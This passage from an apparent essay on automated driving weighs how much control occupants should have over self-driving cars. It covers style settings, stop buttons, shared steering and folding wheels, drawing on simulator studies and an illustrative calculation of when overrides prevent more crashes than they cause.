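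A style setting cannot correct an error, because a car that has not detected a lane closure will enter it whichever style is set. But it might make people more willing to ride. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar effect in forecasting. They asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 percent of those who could not adjust the model's forecasts chose to use the model, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

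How much leeway people had made little difference to whether they chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71 percent when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with 5 and 68 percent with 2. People did not use all the leeway they had, and those allowed 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

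In a third experiment, participants made ten forecasts with the model, saw it make mistakes, and then chose a method for ten more. Being able to adjust the model in the first round made people more willing to use it unchanged in the second. Thirty percent of those who could adjust it at first later chose it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who could not.

This helped because the model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' own. In the second round, people who used only their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted them by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.25 for those who adjusted them without limit. Participants chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

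The equivalent in a car would be a narrow range of settings that the engineers consider safe. For example, a rider could choose a following distance between 1.5 and 3 seconds, which is 21 to 42 metres at 50 km/h. The comparison with forecasting is limited, because Dietvorst and colleagues did not test people's reactions to a far worse model and the participants risked only a small bonus. The experiments show that slight control makes people accept a machine, whether or not that acceptance is justified.

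### Commands for single manoeuvres

In the 2000s, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed conduct-by-wire, in which the driver selects one manoeuvre at a time, such as "change to the left lane" or "turn right". The car then works out the path and speed and steers. Several Level 2 systems already do this for lane changes. The driver taps the indicator, and the car moves over when it finds a gap.

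The car has to check that each manoeuvre is safe, or a careless command could cause a crash. The occupant can therefore choose only among actions that pass this check. Manoeuvre commands are good for expressing a preference but poor for correcting the car's perception errors. If the software misclassifies a closed lane as open, it will offer that lane. Choosing a command also takes time, so commands suit a car that is stuck better than one about to hit something. A command to reverse could have helped the woman in San Francisco, provided the road behind her was clear.

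Avgousti's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, tested a very simple form of occupant control. Thirty-six people rode in a simulated Level 5 car in virtual reality. An "Inform" button made the car slow down. An "Intervene" button reversed what the car was doing, so a moving car stopped and a stopping car drove on. Both effects wore off after seven seconds. Everyone took three rides in the same order: one without buttons, one with buttons, and one with buttons and explanations such as "Obstacle ahead".

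Participants rated their trust in the car only after the last ride. The 17 people who spoke well of the buttons rated their trust at 5.03 out of 7 on average, and the other 19 rated theirs at 4.35. The difference was just significant (p = 0.047). It was the only significant result among the thesis's six main comparisons, and six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about one time in four. The people who spoke well of the buttons pressed them less often in the last ride, 6.18 times on average against 8.52 for the others, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.184).

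Avgousti's experiment cannot show that optional controls increase trust, although Avgousti concludes that they can. Everyone had the buttons when they rated the car, so there was no comparison group without them. People who already trusted the car may simply have liked its buttons too. Those who said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation trusted the car more and pressed the buttons less.

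The last ride took about ten minutes and included five awkward events, such as a van blocking the lane, all of which the car could handle by itself. Participants knew they should press a button only when they thought it necessary, yet they pressed about seven times on average. Some presses may have been playful because the ride was in a simulator, and others were for comfort, such as wanting more room when passing the van. The Intervene button could also do harm, because pressing it as the car braked for a blocked road made the car ignore the obstacle.

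Twelve of the 36 participants preferred the ride with no control to the ride with buttons but no explanations. One wrote that having control without explanations was stressful "because I feel like I HAVE to intervene". Buttons can make passengers feel responsible for watching the road again.

### Steering together

In 2003, Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA proposed a horse and its rider as a model for automation. A horse sees the path and will not willingly run into a tree, and the rider can feel through the reins what it is about to do. The rider can direct the horse closely with tight reins, or loosen them and let it find its own way while keeping contact and being able to tighten them again.

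Under haptic shared control, a motor pushes the steering wheel towards the automation's target angle, and the push grows as the wheel gets further from that angle. The driver feels the push and can go along with it or resist. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) used a weak setting of 5.96 newton metres per radian and a strong one of 18.46. A driver holding the wheel 30 degrees from the target would feel a push of about 3 newton metres at the weak setting and nearly 10 at the strong one.

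Under traded control, either the driver or the car steers, but not both at once. Tesla's Autosteer works roughly this way, since turning the wheel firmly enough switches it off. Some drivers did this by accident, which left nobody steering the car.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements with 24 drivers in a simulator. The car had a steering wheel but no pedals, and drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane road. On each run, which lasted less than two minutes, drivers had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic. Everyone drove once by hand, then four times with each arrangement, in random order. In every automated run, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

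In the traded version, a light push on the wheel (0.2 newton metres) gave the driver full control. The automation gradually resumed steering after the driver had stopped pushing for one second. In the shared version, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time.

Drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations faster with haptic shared control than with traded control, and they needed less force. Their shortest time to collision was also 0.35 standard deviations longer, a smaller advantage but probably a more reliable one. George and colleagues timed reactions from the start of the car's faulty manoeuvre. With shared control, they stopped timing when the driver's force first opposed the automation's, and with traded control, when the driver took over from the automation. Some of the large gap in reaction times may come from that difference.

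Drivers also felt more in control and trusted the car more with haptic shared control. But across both arrangements, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported *more* control (p = 0.01), the reverse of what George and colleagues had predicted. Complacency is one possible reason, though it does not explain why haptic shared control had both higher control ratings and faster reactions. Another is that late reactions need bigger corrections, which may feel more like steering.

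Drivers felt that the car understood them better when its force on the wheel clashed less with theirs, even though the automation was following a recorded path and could not adapt to them.

George and colleagues call their results preliminary. The drivers were 23 to 36 years old, mostly students and academics. They could not brake and faced no real danger, and the two versions were deliberately simple, with no warning sounds or requests to take over. A bigger limitation is that the study cannot show whether shared steering keeps drivers attentive. A supervising driver's attention falls over weeks in which nothing goes wrong, but this experiment had only 14 minutes of driving, the system failed on every automated run, and the drivers had been told that it might. There is good reason to think shared steering might help, since a driver who steers all the time has less chance to drift off, but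 it would also take away much of the ease that people buy these systems for.

### A wheel that folds away

A folding wheel gives the occupant the most control, but only some of the time. The car hands over control when the person wants to drive and the wheel comes out, and the person becomes a passenger when the car drives and the wheel folds away. In 2015, Volvo showed an interior in which the wheel retracts and the seat reclines when the car takes over. In 2025, the start-up Tensor announced a Level 4 car for private owners with a folding wheel made by the airbag supplier Autoliv.

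A folding steering wheel makes the person's role plain, which a permanent wheel does not, but it is out of reach if the system fails suddenly while the wheel is folded away. If the wheel took 5 seconds to unfold and the person needed another 7 to understand the situation and respond, a car at 100 km/h would travel 333 metres before anyone steered. A folding wheel is useful for driving beyond the area where the system works, or for moving a car that has already stopped. The person must still be able to drive, and people who rarely drive get worse at it.

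Police and road crews need a way to move a stopped robotaxi, and Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, has an on-screen joystick for this. A rider found it in September 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. Tesla intends it for emergency workers, who must first call support and show their badge. TechSpot describes a display with the joystick on one side and the car's camera view on the other. As with the voice link that California requires, they depend on someone answering the call.

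### When an override helps

Any control with which a person can overrule the car does some good and some harm. It makes people safer overall only if

*failures prevented × harm avoided each time > needless interventions × harm caused each time.*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some distance a car makes 100 errors, each of which would cause a crash. An attentive occupant with a steering wheel catches 60 of them, but also grabs the wheel needlessly 2,000 times, causing a crash one time in 100. An inattentive occupant catches only 5 errors. They grab the wheel needlessly 500 times, but because they are startled when they do, they cause a crash one time in 25.

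| Occupant | Car's dangerous errors | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 fewer |
| Inattentive | 100 | 5 | 20 | 15 more |
| Attentive | 10 | 6 | 20 | 14 more |
| Inattentive | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 19.5 more |

In the worse car, having a wheel helps an attentive occupant but harms an inattentive one. Once the car makes only 10 errors, the wheel harms both. This assumes that people grab the wheel needlessly as often in a good car as in a bad one. If needless interventions also fell tenfold, they would cause 2 crashes, fewer than the attentive occupant would prevent. The Delft participants pressed their buttons about seven times in a car that needed no help, so good driving does not seem to stop people from intervening.

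A pull-over button changes the calculation because a needless press usually does little harm. Suppose one needless press in 1,000 causes a crash, and the button is too slow for most errors, so the attentive occupant prevents only 3 of the 10 crashes. They would still prevent more than the 2 they cause. The inattentive occupant would cause as many crashes as they prevent, 0.5 of each.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in a driving simulator. Their 48 participants drove at 60 km/h until a pedestrian, deer or vehicle appeared about one second ahead, and the automation swerved to avoid it. For a third of the participants, the automation took over the steering completely. The others could resist it, at either the strong or the weak setting. On the last run, the automation failed. For half of each group it did not react to an obstacle, and for the other half it swerved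 into oncoming traffic for no reason.

| Collisions | Driver cut off from steering | Strong automation | Weak automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation worked | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation swerved wrongly | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers who could easily overrule the automation fought it when it was right and hit 23 percent of the obstacles. They did best when it was wrong, although the difference was not statistically significant when the automation did nothing. If these rates held generally and the automation failed to act in 10 of 1,000 emergencies, drivers who could easily overrule it would have about 227 collisions, and drivers who were cut off from the steering would have about 8. Drivers who could easily overrule the automation would have fewer collisions only if it failed to act in more than about 31 percent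 of emergencies.

The figure is rough because only eight drivers in each group experienced each kind of failure, and everyone had been told that the automation would always help. It also applies only to emergencies that leave about a second to act. Mike Johns's Waymo, however, circled a car park for minutes, and a rider in a car heading for floodwater may have time to notice. Failures like these don't require quick reactions, and a stop button is likely to be more useful than a steering wheel.

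Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest letting the automation resist firmly when its confidence is high and yield when its confidence is low. That would help with failures the car can detect, but not when the car's confidence is high and it is wrong, which is when the person most needs to overrule it. A supervised car could instead use its driver-monitoring camera to yield more easily to someone who has been watching the road.

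### Comfort without control

Operators have a commercial reason to offer buttons whether or not they prevent crashes. *'A Storm of Cybercabs'* (Condon, 2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans say they are uncomfortable with driverless cars. One of the Delft participants said that being able to intervene gave "peace of mind, even though I hardly used it". The comfort comes from having the button, and the panic patients were calmer for having a dial that did nothing, so a button that did very little might comfort passengers just as well.

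Tesla's wording is fairly careful. It promises riders that they can always "request the ride to pull over or stop", which leaves the decision to the car. But a ceiling button labelled STOP implies that pressing it will stop the car. A frightened rider who presses it and sees the car drive on may keep pressing when they should be pulling the door lever or calling for help.

A supervising driver has to catch the car's mistakes, so comfort without actual control gives them false security. Anything that makes them feel safe without making them readier to act is dangerous. But feeling safe and being ready can go together. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with Tesla drivers and found that some felt safe even when the car braked badly, because they could overrule it at once. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost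 all the time in case of sudden braking. That driver felt as much in control as they actually were, and their control depended on staying ready.

For a passenger, a comforting button does less harm and may even correct an exaggerated fear. But it is equally comforting in a safe taxi and a dangerous one, so it could make passengers worse at choosing whether to ride and with which service. Researchers could test this by offering people two services with different published crash rates, adding a stop button to the more dangerous one for half of them, and comparing how many people in each half chose it.

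Better feedback would give occupants a more accurate sense of how much control they have. Some Delft participants were unsure whether their button presses changed anything, and Avgousti recommends a light or sound to confirm that the car has registered them. A robotaxi could also show where it intends to stop and how long that will take. Riders could then learn on an ordinary trip, for example, that pulling over on a motorway takes 40 seconds, and would know what to expect when they need the button.
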